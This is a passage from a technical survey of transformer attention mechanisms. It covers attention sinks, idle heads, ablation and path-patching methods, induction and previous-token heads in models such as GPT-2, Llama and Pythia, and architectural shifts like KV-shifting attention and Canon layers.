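| Gemma 3 12B | 25% | 74.1% → 71.1% | 10.2 → 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 65.3% → 52.4% | 7.7 → 20.6 |

The small losses at 12.5% suggest that many of these heads are close to idle. But perplexity nearly tripled in Llama 3.1 8B, so some of the heads removed there must have contributed something. Damage can also fail to show up in multiple-choice scores. At 12.5%, Qwen3 4B lost only about one point on MMLU, but its accuracy on mathematical word problems fell from 86% to 32%.

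Some of the removed heads may be idle on most text and active on the rest. Guo and colleagues found such a head in the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, the model whose attention maps Zhang and colleagues plotted. It attends to many different tokens in code but almost entirely to the first token in Wikipedia articles. Other removed heads may add a constant vector that later layers rely on. Replacing each head's output with its average, instead of zero, would help to separate these cases because it would preserve a constant contribution.

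Removing sink heads can do little harm, even though removing the start token does a lot. In one of the small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with a fixed start token, leaving that token out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The toy no-op task offers a likely explanation. In that task, setting the sink's value to zero did no harm, but forcing the idle positions to attend elsewhere did. Deleting an idle head removes an output that was already small, whereas deleting its sink makes the head add unwanted values to the residual stream. Part of the increase in loss could also be because the model was trained only on texts with the start token.

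The length of a head's output, relative to others in its layer, is a better guide to whether the head is idle than its attention to the first token. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared 12 scores in 14 language models by using each score to choose which heads to switch off for each input, then checking MMLU accuracy. The most reliable score was the average length of a head's output divided by the average for its layer. It ranked first in 8 models and among the top three in 13. The division matters because typical lengths vary greatly with depth. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value vector of length 1 could be the longest in the first layer and the shortest in the last.

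On average, they could switch off more than 12% of heads while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original. Relying on first-token attention would have missed more than 7% of inactive heads, since a head can also be idle by attending to several tokens with small values. Barbero and colleagues counted a much larger share of heads, 46%, as strong sinks in Llama 3.1 8B. The two figures come from different texts and measures, but the gap is a reason not to treat every strong sink as dispensable.

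### Units that do spread information

The most direct evidence of informative broadcasting in a language model comes from breaking its attention layers into smaller parts. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, trained a replacement for each attention layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Each replacement has about 32,000 small units in place of the layer's 32 heads, and only 128 of them are active at any position. A unit has an attention pattern like a head, but its value is a single number and its output always points in the same direction. Its activity at position $i$ is

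$$z_i = \sum_{j \le i} P_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

so it is possible to see how much each earlier token contributes, with the value already included. A sink with a value of zero would contribute nothing to $z_i$, however much attention it received.

He and colleagues noticed that some of these units carry information from topic words to all the later tokens in a sentence. One responds to words about the presidency, and others to alcohol addiction, medication instructions or terms of service. He and colleagues suggest that such units keep track of the topic and raise the probability of words that fit it. Their contribution depends on what the text is about, unlike a constant vector.

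This is much closer to the broadcast in the identity task than a first-token stripe is, although the evidence is limited. He and colleagues found the topic units by inspection and did not report how common they are. They present the units' function as a hypothesis and do not show that removing a unit changes the model's choice of words. Stable rank is uninformative here because a unit with only one output direction has a stable rank of 1 by design. The units are also not the model's own heads. About a quarter of all the units He and colleagues learned are spread over several heads, so an informative broadcast may not appear as a clear stripe in any one head's map.

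### What would settle the Llama 2 stripes

Zhang and colleagues suggested that the similar stripes in Llama 2's deep layers are broadcasts. If so, the model can lose a few of these layers with little harm because the others supply much the same information. Idle heads would explain the similarity and the small effect of removal equally well. Their maps would look alike because they all attend to the same sink, and removing them would have little effect because they add little to the output.

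Removing late layers can also harm a model. When Sok and colleagues removed a quarter of the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, working backwards from the end but keeping the last layer, MMLU accuracy fell from 65% to 52% and perplexity rose from 7.7 to about 1,200. Removing a layer also removes its feed-forward part, so even a small drop in performance would not show what its attention heads were doing.

The position of a stripe is a first clue to whether the head is broadcasting or idle. In Zhang and colleagues' prompt about John's name, a stripe at the first position cannot carry the name, because the causal mask keeps later tokens out of that position's vector. A stripe at "John" or at the full stop that follows could carry it, but Guo and colleagues note that punctuation often serves as a sink in Llama 2.

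A striped head is idle on a prompt if the vector it adds to the residual stream is close to zero in length, compared with those of the other heads in its layer. If the vector is longer, swapping in a value from another prompt can show whether it carries information. One would run the same prompt with "Mary" in place of "John", take the head's value at the attended position and insert it into the original run. The three possibilities predict different results.

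| | Idle head | Constant broadcast | Informative broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the added vector | Near zero | Ordinary | Ordinary |
| Effect of setting the sink's value to zero | Small | Can be large | Can be large |
| Effect of inserting the value from the "Mary" prompt | Small | Small | Shifts the output towards "Mary" |

If several heads broadcast the name, changing one might have no visible effect, so the test would have to change all the striped heads together.

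## What removing or replacing heads shows

An attention map cannot show whether a model uses a head's output, so researchers remove or replace that output and see how the predictions change.

### Ways to remove or replace a head

Zero ablation sets a head's output to zero. If predictions get worse, the model depended on something in that output, but perhaps only a constant. Suppose a head always adds 10 in one direction, and adds 1 or −1 in another depending on the name it attends to. Later layers may have adapted to the 10, so zero ablation could make predictions much worse for reasons unrelated to names. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average, which keeps the 10 and removes only the part that varies.

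The choice of texts for the average matters too. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". One name occurs twice in each of these sentences, so an average over them would still contain the information that a name is repeated. The researchers instead averaged over sentences with three different names.

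For their main results, Olsson and colleagues used a pattern-preserving ablation, which removes a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but leaves those heads' attention patterns unchanged. This suits induction heads, which affect the prediction through what they copy. But it can make a previous-token head look unimportant, because that head contributes to an induction circuit by changing the keys, and therefore the attention pattern, of a later head. A full ablation removes that contribution as well.

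Activation patching replaces a head's output with its output on another prompt, for example the same sentence with different names. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, limits the change to one route, such as from head $h$ to the keys of a later head $r$:

1. Run the model on both prompts and save every head's output.
2. Run the original prompt again with all heads fixed at their original outputs, except $h$, which gets its output from the other prompt. Record the keys that $r$ would now compute.
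3. Run the original prompt once more with those keys in $r$, and let everything after $r$ respond.

A change in the prediction shows that $h$ matters through the keys of $r$, but not that $h$ performs a shift, since the model might rely on the small weights that $h$ gives to other tokens. The direct test is to replace the head's attention pattern with an exact shift, as Zhang and colleagues did in their toy model. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research did the same in two-layer attention-only models and reported the result in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99% of the loss caused by removing the head, so in these models the head was very nearly a pure shift. The induction head did more than the textbook rule of attending to exact matches and otherwise to the first token, which recovered only about 65%. Adding two-token matches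 recovered another 10%.

### Removing induction heads, in 2022 and since

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In attention-only models of up to six layers, almost all of this improvement came from induction heads. Removing most other heads increased the improvement, apparently because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning, but the researchers considered this only suggestive evidence that induction heads were the main mechanism. They ran no ablations on their larger models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, so the evidence for those models was mainly correlational.

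Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested the effect of ablating heads in Llama 3 8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by how well they attended to the right positions in repeated random tokens, then applied mean ablation to the top 1% or 3% (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024 heads). As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

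The abstract tasks had arbitrary labels. In one, a sequence of four letters was labeled "Foo" if the letters alternated, as in P L P L, and "Bar" if they were random. The ordinary language tasks included judging reviews and answering questions about a passage. The table shows Llama's accuracy in percent after ten examples.

| Task | Full model | Without top 1% | Without top 3% | Without random 3% |
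|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Pairs of word categories | 99.4 | 96.2 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
| Is a sentence subjective? | 74.7 | 60.7 | 60.3 | 69.9 |
| Yes/no questions on a passage | 79.6 | 78.2 | 69.9 | 75.6 |
| Sentiment of reviews | 94.6 | 92.5 | 93.7 | 94.4 |
| Same reviews, labels "Foo" and "Bar" | 94.0 | 70.7 | 70.5 | 92.5 |

Guessing would give 50% on the two abstract tasks, so without 3% of its heads the model could barely recognise alternating letters. The last two rows use the same reviews with different labels. The ablation had little effect with "Positive" and "Negative", where the model can rely on what it learned in pretraining, but accuracy fell by more than 23 points with "Foo" and "Bar", which it has to learn from the examples. InternLM2-20B lost less than 2 points on the "Foo" and "Bar" version, so it doesn't show this contrast. Its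 accuracy on alternating letters fell from 88.1% to 72.5%, still well above chance.

Crosbie and Shutova also express the effects as a share of the gain from the ten examples, which can make small changes look large. For review sentiment, the examples had raised accuracy by only 2.2 points, so the reported fall of 113% is about two and a half points.

A second experiment left the heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. In Llama, this did nearly as much damage as removing the heads. In InternLM2, it often did more, and accuracy on alternating letters fell to 61.2%. A head that can't attend to its usual target may add unwanted values to the residual stream, as it might when an attention sink is removed.

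The importance of induction heads also depends on how much text there is to search. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares them with function-vector heads, which carry a representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Early in a 4,096-token context, but after the first few tokens, removing function-vector heads did more harm than removing induction heads. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position and eventually became larger in two of the model types studied.

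### Testing previous-token heads in larger models

These experiments removed the heads that find and copy a match but left the earlier shift in place. Xu instead removed eight or nine previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The models' accuracy at completing a repeated pair of random tokens fell to about zero, but it was only 1% to 5% to begin with, so it could not have fallen far. Li provided stronger evidence by removing the sine part from single heads, which sharply raised the induction loss.

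A previous-token head can also carry something other than the previous token. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave Gemma 2 9B examples such as "1+1=3" and "2+2=5", and the model then answered "3+3=" with 7. When they replaced the outputs of six late heads with those heads' outputs on a prompt of ordinary sums, accuracy on the altered sums fell from 86% to zero and the model went back to ordinary addition.

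Path patching to the values of these six heads identified earlier heads that attend from each example's answer to the equals sign before it. Ye and colleagues think that the model has already worked out the ordinary answer, 2, at the equals sign. The previous-token heads would then move this expected answer to the position of the 3, where the model can detect that the two differ by one. If they are right, the operation is a shift, but it moves the result of a calculation, and the later heads use that result in their values instead of their keys.

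### Two previous-token heads in GPT-2 small's name task

The best-studied previous-token heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for the sentence about Mary and John. The researchers scored the model by the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". This difference averaged 3.56, which makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

They worked backwards from the output with path patching. The heads with the largest positive direct effect on the difference attend from the last position to "Mary" and copy the name. The queries of these name movers depend on four heads that steer attention away from John. Those four get their values partly from two induction heads at the second "John", which attend to "went", the token after the first "John". The induction heads' keys at "went" depend mainly on heads 2.2 and 4.11 (layer and head, counting from zero). Both attend mostly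 to the previous token, and on random tokens they had the two highest previous-token scores in the model. Head 4.11 is the sharp head from the forum study of GPT-2's position vectors.

Wang and colleagues then tested the circuit of 26 heads in isolation, with mean ablation of everything outside it except the feed-forward parts.

| What remains | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Full model | 3.56 |
| Circuit alone | 3.10 |
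| Circuit without 2.2 | 2.28 |
| Circuit without 4.11 | 1.75 |
| Circuit without either | 1.31 |

Removing either head has a noticeable effect even when the other is present, so neither can fully replace the other. With both removed, the circuit still favours Mary, probably because other heads detect the second "John" by attending directly to the first.

This is the same arrangement as in the induction circuit, but here the induction heads appear to pass the position of the first "John" to later heads rather than predict "went" after the second "John". When Wang and colleagues altered this position information in the outputs of the induction heads and the heads that detect duplicates, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they altered the four steering heads. Changing the names but keeping their positions had less than 8% of that effect. They did not work out how the induction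 heads produce the position signal.

### Changing the prompt

The circuit seems to find the names, drop any that occur twice and output the one that is left. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested prompts where this rule should fail. One prompt adds "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink, so both names occur twice. GPT-2 small still gave Mary a higher logit than John, but the difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12, and to 1.23 with a third "Mary".

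The isolated circuit did better than the whole model, scoring 2.72 and 3.17 on the two new prompts. Nainani and colleagues traced this to the ablation, which cut every route outside the circuit, including those that would have carried information about the second "Mary". This left only John's repetition to detect, which effectively gave the circuit the answer. An isolated circuit can therefore score well because of what the researchers removed.

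Repeating the path patching on the new prompts turned up the same 26 heads, with extra connections from the repeated mentions of Mary. Of the two previous-token heads, 4.11 attended about equally to both names from the tokens that follow them, while 2.2 strongly favoured whichever name came first. A pure shift would treat both names alike, so on these prompts 4.11 is close to a pure shift and 2.2 is not.

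Nainani and colleagues suggest that head 2.2 helps determine which repeated name the model suppresses. The direction of the effect is puzzling, though. If head 2.2 records the first name more strongly, the circuit should suppress that name more, yet the model did better when Mary came first. They leave the details to future work.

### Separating a copied name from a noticed repetition

A head that makes "John" more likely at the end of a sentence might be copying the name from an earlier position or responding to the fact that it occurs twice. Removing the head cannot show which, but *Copying Before Suppression* (Dahiya and Blondin, 2026) describes a test that distinguishes the two.

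Dahiya and Blondin used Pythia models from early in training, when the models wrongly favour the repeated name. After 2,000 steps, the 160-million-parameter model favoured the right name in only 32% of prompts. They first replaced the whole residual stream at the second "John", in a band of early layers, with the state from a prompt that had another name there. This raised the logit difference by 0.95. Using a random vector of the same length instead raised it by 0.92, so the improvement came from destroying the original state. That state held both John's identity and any sign of repetition, so the result could not show which of the two had lowered the logit difference.

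Next they looked for heads whose removal made the model favor the right name more strongly. They chose these heads using one set of prompts and tested them on others with different names and sentence templates. To avoid inserting a competing name, they replaced each head's final output with its average over many prompts without a repetition. This improved the logit difference in every model, so the heads' original outputs had been making it worse, but it did not show what information those outputs contained.

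The decisive test changes only the value vectors that these heads read at the first mention. For a prompt with the same name at both mentions, Dahiya and Blondin made a second prompt with a different name at the first mention and the same name at the second. They took the chosen heads' values at the first mention from this second prompt and inserted them into the original run. If $s$ is the position of the first mention, the direct change in a head's output at position $i$ is

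$$\Delta h_i = P_{i,s}\, W_O\,(v_s' - v_s),$$

where $v_s'$ is the inserted value. The text itself still contains the repetition. Heads that merely favour whichever name is repeated should go on favouring the original one, whereas heads that copy should switch to the new name. The table shows the change in each name's logit.

| Model | Heads changed | Original name | Inserted name |
|---|---|---|---|
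| Pythia 160M | 21 | −2.03 | +2.26 |
| Pythia 160M, separate training run | 12 | −0.48 | +0.55 |
| Pythia 410M | 17 | −0.73 | +0.75 |
| Pythia 1B | 22 | −0.36 | +0.42 |

In every model the support moved to the inserted name, and the two changes were about the same size. This is direct evidence of copying, because the heads pass on a name's identity and make the model more likely to output it. The evidence applies to each set of heads as a whole. Some heads are in early layers, so a changed value can pass through several heads before it reaches the output, and individual heads may have different roles. Dahiya and Blondin ran the test only at this early stage, so we can't conclude from it that the same heads copy names in the finished models.

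### Why a small effect can mislead

Other heads can take over when some are removed. Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Heads that had previously contributed little now copied Mary's name. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39% of the recovery to two late heads that normally lower the probability of names that earlier heads have copied. With less copying, these heads suppress less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports similar compensation on ordinary text in Pythia 1B, where many heads in later layers were partly replaceable.

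Removing several similar heads together reduces this problem. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing one induction head hardly affected the recognition of repeated patterns, but removing more than three disabled it, according to *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). Even removing every known head of one kind may not be enough. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports zero-ablating all the identified induction heads in three models that were learning artificial sequences. The models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, but the one with 3 billion stayed above it, perhaps because it had another mechanism or because the selection missed some induction heads.

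A large effect from removing a head should be compared with the effect of removing other components. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that in Pythia 70M, removing the strongest induction head lowered a copying score by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward part of the same layer lowered it by 2.16. The feed-forward part cannot move information between positions, so a component can be necessary for copying even if it doesn't move the copied information.

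The choice of test text matters because the same head can have different functions in different texts. GPT-2 small's induction heads copy tokens in repeated random text but mainly signal a position in the name task, so a test that looked only for copied names would miss their function in that task. A head's role can also change during training. In the released Pythia 160M, the copying heads that harmed performance on the name task at step 2,000 eventually improved it. At some point in between, removing them would presumably have had almost no effect on the average score, even if they were still copying names.

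## What happens when a model is given the operation or trained for it

Ablation removes an operation from a trained model. Researchers have also added operations, either by building a shift or copying mechanism into the architecture or by adding training text on which copying improves prediction. If heads in an ordinary model learn to perform an operation, a model that has it from the start should need fewer of those heads. Abilities that depend on the operation should also appear earlier in training, or in models with fewer layers.

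### Smeared keys

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues found that in-context learning appeared abruptly in their models with two or more layers. The gap between the loss at the 50th token and the lower loss at the 500th grew from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models never developed much of either, but they differ from deeper models in many ways, so the comparison is weak evidence that induction heads cause in-context learning.

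They therefore changed the architecture so that each key is a mixture of two:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a)\,k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(a)\big)\,k_{j-1} .$$

Each head has its own trainable number $a$, which the function $\sigma$ turns into a weight between 0 and 1 on each position's own key. When the weight is 1, the head is ordinary. When it is 0, every position after the first carries the key of the token before it, which is what the previous-token head contributes to an induction circuit. The values don't change, so a head that finds a position by the token before it still reads the token at that position.

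When models were given the operation, the jump in in-context learning occurred in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones. If induction heads produce the jump, we would expect the first result and might expect the second.

This is better evidence than two curves that rise together, because the researchers changed one and the other changed too. But smeared keys give every head information about the previous token, so the result fits any mechanism that needs this information in its keys, of which induction is only the simplest known. Olsson and colleagues rated the evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones, which may have further mechanisms. They also noted that the mechanism could change later in training.

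### KV-shifting attention

Xu and colleagues extended the idea to values in 2024. In their KV-shifting attention, each head mixes both its keys and its values with those of the previous position:

$$\hat k_j = \alpha_1 k_j + \alpha_2 k_{j-1}, \qquad \hat v_j = \beta_1 v_j + \beta_2 v_{j-1}, \qquad k_0 = v_0 = 0 .$$

The queries do not change. The four coefficients start between 0 and 1, with each pair adding up to 1, but training can make them negative or larger than 1.

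Take the text A B C A again, where the next token should be B. Setting $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$ makes keys come from the previous token, and setting $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_2 = 0$ makes values come from the current one. Suppose a query for A scores 5 against a key for A and 0 against any other key.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A |
| Key | none | A | B | C |
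| Value | A | B | C | A |
| Score for the query A | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Attention weight | 0.007 | 0.98 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The head at position four reads B with a weight of 0.98, without needing an earlier layer. With ordinary keys, the same query would match positions one and four and retrieve another A. The zero at the start also removes the two-layer circuit's edge case at position one. Smeared keys leave the first key unchanged, so positions one and two would tie in this example. A start token would prevent the tie.

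In the identity task, Zhang and colleagues shifted the values by hand, moving the key item's value back to the anchor's position. A language model can't do this, because a position that attends to itself would then read the next token, which it has to predict. Moving the anchor's key forward to the key item's position has the same effect without revealing future tokens.

Xu and colleagues first tested KV-shifting attention on random sequences over 8,000 tokens in which a repeated token always had the same successor. An ordinary one-layer model could not learn the task. A one-layer model with KV-shifting attention learned it perfectly, and much faster than an ordinary two-layer model. Increasing the ordinary model from two layers to four did not make it learn faster. Both kinds of model did equally well at memorising what followed each of about 200 fixed token pairs.

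They then trained language models from scratch with and without the change. The averages below cover eight benchmarks.

| Model | Benchmark | Ordinary attention | KV-shifting attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | Average | 36.5 | 38.6 |
| | MMLU | 37.3 | 40.9 |
| 19 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | Average | 38.1 | 38.8 |
| | MMLU | 42.7 | 43.3 |

The gains from KV-shifting attention are modest. At 2.9 billion parameters, its lead over the ordinary model was slightly smaller than the 2.4 points the ordinary model gained over its last 80 billion training tokens. Xu and colleagues trained each of these models only once, on private data. In a smaller test with 1.5 billion parameters and five random seeds, though, KV-shifting attention had the lower training loss with every seed.

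Xu and colleagues suggest that the gains come from better induction, but this is less clear. The coefficients in the trained 2.9-billion-parameter model show how its heads use the shift. The model has 128 sets of keys and values, each shared by several heads.

| | Current token's value has the larger coefficient | Previous token's value has the larger coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Current token's key has the larger coefficient** | 50 | 9 |
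| **Previous token's key has the larger coefficient** | 17 | 52 |

Only the 17 sets in the lower left have the arrangement from the example. The random starting values would have put about 32 sets in each cell, so training moved most heads away from induction. In 102 of the 128 sets, the key and the value come mainly from the same token, as they do in ordinary attention. A model may need only a few induction heads, so these counts don't refute the explanation, but other explanations are possible. KV shifting may also have made training easier. At a very high learning rate, the ordinary 1.5-billion-parameter model diverged with all five seeds, while the KV-shifting model didn't diverge with any.

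### Built-in shifts in larger models

A head that attends to the previous token has to score every earlier token and then ignore almost all of them. At position 1,000, it computes 1,000 scores to do what one addition could do. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* describes a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. It gives this wasted computation as the reason for adding a "smear module", since several heads in a transformer commonly become previous-token heads.

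Commercial developers have adopted similar designs. *Baichuan-M1* (2025), a report from the company where Xu and colleagues worked, describes a 14-billion-parameter medical model trained on 20 trillion tokens. The model applies a short convolution, which is a weighted sum of shifts, to its keys and values. The company tested the convolution's effect only in a 1.5-billion-parameter version. Leaving it out lowered the average score on seven benchmarks from 62.5 to 59.7, and accuracy at finding a sentence hidden in a long text from 93.6 to 88.4.

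The largest controlled test is by Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*. It concerns Canon layers, which add to each position a weighted sum of its own vector and the three before it:

$$h'_t = h_t + \sum_{r=0}^{3} w_r \odot h_{t-r} .$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each entry has its own learned weight for each distance. Canon layers can go in four places in every transformer layer: before and inside the attention part, and before and inside the feed-forward part. Together they add at most 0.15% to the parameter count.

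Allen-Zhu trained 16 transformers, half of them with Canon layers, with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on 1 or 2 trillion tokens. At every size, the worst model with Canon layers had a higher benchmark average than the best model without them. At 8 billion parameters, Canon layers raised MMLU accuracy from 60.6% to 62.4%, and the Canon model reached the ordinary model's final score with about 28% fewer tokens. The reduction in tokens was similar at smaller sizes. In earlier experiments with 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, the gain was smaller than the variation between random seeds. This is a reason to be careful with single small comparisons, including some of those for KV-shifting attention.

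These results cannot be attributed to the shift alone, because the Canon models also applied rotary position encoding to only a quarter of each head's dimensions. They did so because earlier experiments suggested that Canon layers partly replace rotary encoding in handling nearby tokens. This is a small sign of substitution, but the measured saving reflects both changes together. The benefit also does not seem to require an exact shift. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), an earlier part of the same series based on artificial tasks, even Canon layers with random weights helped substantially.

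Clearer evidence of substitution comes from linear-attention models, which replace the attention pattern with a fixed-size memory and differ in how elaborately they update it. Allen-Zhu compared a simple version with one that reads what the memory already holds before correcting it. The more elaborate model scored higher at every size, by up to 1.1 points on the benchmark average. After both received Canon layers, their scores were within 0.3 points of each other and their training losses were nearly the same. Much of the elaborate model's advantage on these benchmarks apparently came from moving information between neighbouring tokens, which Canon layers let the simple model do too.

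Access to neighbouring tokens did not solve every retrieval problem. In one test, the text gives the birth years of three people, then pairs each with another person born in the same year, and the model has to give the birth year of someone in the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right a third of the time. Most models scored close to that with or without Canon layers, and the 8-billion-parameter transformers reached only about 50%.

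A fixed mixture may also be too rigid. In *Dynamic Short Convolutions Improve Transformers*, Sieberling, Runwal and colleagues (2026) let the weights depend on the input, so that a model can use neighbouring tokens more at some positions than at others. This worked better than fixed weights in models with 150 million to 2 billion parameters. When they applied it to queries, keys and values, an ordinary transformer needed an estimated 1.33 times as much computation to do equally well. The advantage over fixed weights fits the observation that some heads in pretrained models attend to the previous token only when it is of a certain kind, such as an apostrophe.

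Two much larger open models now include short convolutions: Inkling, with 975 billion parameters, and Marin, with 535 billion. Hugging Face's *Welcome Inkling by Thinking Machines* explains the intuition that the convolution handles local information and frees the attention layers for other work. The gains in loss and benchmark scores are compatible with this, but determining whether previous-token heads became rarer would require counting them.

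### A copying mechanism at the output

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, did count heads, though they built in a different operation. Their models, published in October 2026, have a second output that points to an earlier position and proposes the token there. Let $\alpha_t(\tau)$ be the weight that this output gives to position $\tau$ when the model is at position $t$. The weights come from queries and keys, as in attention, but the keys and queries are computed from the vectors after the last layer. The probability of copying token $v$ is the total weight on positions that contain it, and the model mixes this with its ordinary prediction:

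$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau), \qquad p(v) = (1-\lambda_t)\,p_{\text{ordinary}}(v) + \lambda_t\,p_{\text{copy}}(v) .$$

The copying output's share of the final prediction, $\lambda_t$, equals $c_t(1 - s_t)$. The ordinary output sets $c_t$, the probability of trying to copy. The term $s_t$ is the weight on a sink that the copying output can use when no earlier token is suitable. In the text A B C A, suppose $c_t = 0.8$ and $s_t = 0.1$, so $\lambda_t = 0.72$. If the copying output puts 0.9 of its weight on the B and the ordinary output gives B a probability of 0.1, the final probability of B is $0.28 \times 0.1 + 0.72 \times 0.9$, or about 0.68.

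To see whether the rest of the model still learned induction heads, Godey and Artzi gave it a random sequence followed by an exact repeat. They counted heads with an average induction score above 0.3 during the repeat. On sequences of 128 tokens, the models with 1.7 billion parameters compare as follows:

| | Ordinary models | Copy-Paste models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 13 to 15 | 4 |

This did not make the Copy-Paste models worse at copying. Those with full attention in at least some layers predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested. At 2,048 tokens, the ordinary model with full attention had a loss of 13.8, worse than the 10.8 it would have had by giving every token equal probability.

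This is the most direct evidence so far that a built-in operation can replace learned heads. A threshold of 0.3 could miss induction spread across weaker heads, but it is the same for both kinds of model, and the difference is large. Even so, the pointer can replace only the second half of an induction circuit. To point at the B in A B C A, it needs a key at position two that records the A before it, and only the layers below can supply that record. The previous-token heads should therefore remain, though a count of induction heads can't test this.

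The Copy-Paste models were also better in general. With full attention, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached the ordinary model's final loss 1.25 times as fast and averaged 63.1% on seven benchmarks, compared with 62.5% for the ordinary model. Godey and Artzi trace most of the gain to the output layer, not to ordinary attention being bad at copying. During training, the error signal starts with one number per vocabulary token and has to pass through a vector with far fewer numbers to reach the rest of the model. In a model with 135 million parameters, this step lost more than 99% of the signal, measured by its norm. The copying output gives the signal a second route, which loses less because it has one number per position instead of one per vocabulary token.

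Two experiments support this explanation. When Godey and Artzi kept the copying output but stopped the error signal from passing through it to the layers below, most of the benefit disappeared. In models that read single bytes, where the vocabulary has only 257 entries and the bottleneck does not exist, the copying output brought no improvement. The drop in induction heads and the rise in performance may therefore have partly different causes.

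### Training on text that repeats

Another approach is to change the training text and keep the architecture the same. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, mixed short copying exercises into ordinary text. Each exercise had 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again, either in the same order or reversed. At the start of training, an exercise came before about half of the natural texts, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end.

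Models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters were trained on natural text alone or on natural text with forward exercises, backward exercises, or both. Models of the same size had the same number of training steps of the same length, so those given exercises trained on less natural text.

Sabry and Belz summarise the effect on induction heads as a reliable increase, but their detailed results are mixed. At the two smaller sizes, models trained with exercises had strong induction heads two or three layers earlier and slightly more heads with positive scores. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on natural text had the earlier and higher peaks, and it had 12 heads with positive scores, compared with 6 in the model trained with forward exercises.

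Few-shot performance did not reliably improve at any size. Averages on 14 standard benchmarks were almost the same. At 1 billion parameters, for example, the average was 24.2 for natural text and 24.3 for the best mixture. On 19 simple tasks, such as capitalising a word or naming the next item in a series, the largest model trained on natural text did clearly better than the others. The exercises also raised perplexity on ordinary text, from 21.8 to about 26 in the smallest models and from 14.1 to 14.9 in the largest.

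Scores for backward copying never exceeded about 0.04, even in models trained on reversed sequences, perhaps partly because of the causal mask. When the second half of a sequence has reached E D, for example, the model has to predict C. The forward circuit works because a token's position can store information about the token before it. The mirror image would need to store information about D at the position of C, but the mask prevents this because D comes later. A head could instead attend to the earlier D and copy the information about C that a previous-token head has stored there. A score based on attention to C would miss such a head, so low scores alone do not prove that the model cannot copy backwards. In KV-shifting attention, attending to D to copy C corresponds to pairing the current token's key with the previous token's value, the rarest of the four arrangements.

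### A visible mechanism and one the model depends on

A high induction score means that a head attends to the right place on a test sequence, but not that the model would do worse without it. Suppose a model must raise the correct token's logit by at least 3 to get an answer right. If one head adds 6, removing it makes the answer wrong. If three heads add 2 each, removing any one of them leaves 4, which is still enough, so the model with more induction heads depends less on each.

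Sabry and Belz call a mechanism "load-bearing" if removing it harms performance. To test whether induction heads are load-bearing, they removed the top 2% of them in each layer and, as a control, the same number of random heads. Each layer has 12 to 24 heads, so this presumably meant removing one head per layer. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy on the 19 simple tasks, first without the induction heads and then without the random ones.

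| Training text | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6 / +17.0 | −14.6 / −4.2 | −19.5 / −4.0 |
| With forward exercises | −4.9 / +7.3 | −10.3 / +3.8 | −14.5 / −2.6 |
| With backward exercises | −5.3 / +5.3 | −8.3 / −1.2 | −12.9 / +0.7 |
| With both | −19.2 / 0.0 | −12.5 / 0.0 | −8.7 / −4.0 |

At every model size, removing induction heads harmed the model trained on natural text most. Sabry and Belz conclude that training on natural text makes the model depend on a few heads, while the exercises produce more redundant ones. They suggest that the early exercises train several heads to do the same job, and that these remain as backups after the exercises stop.

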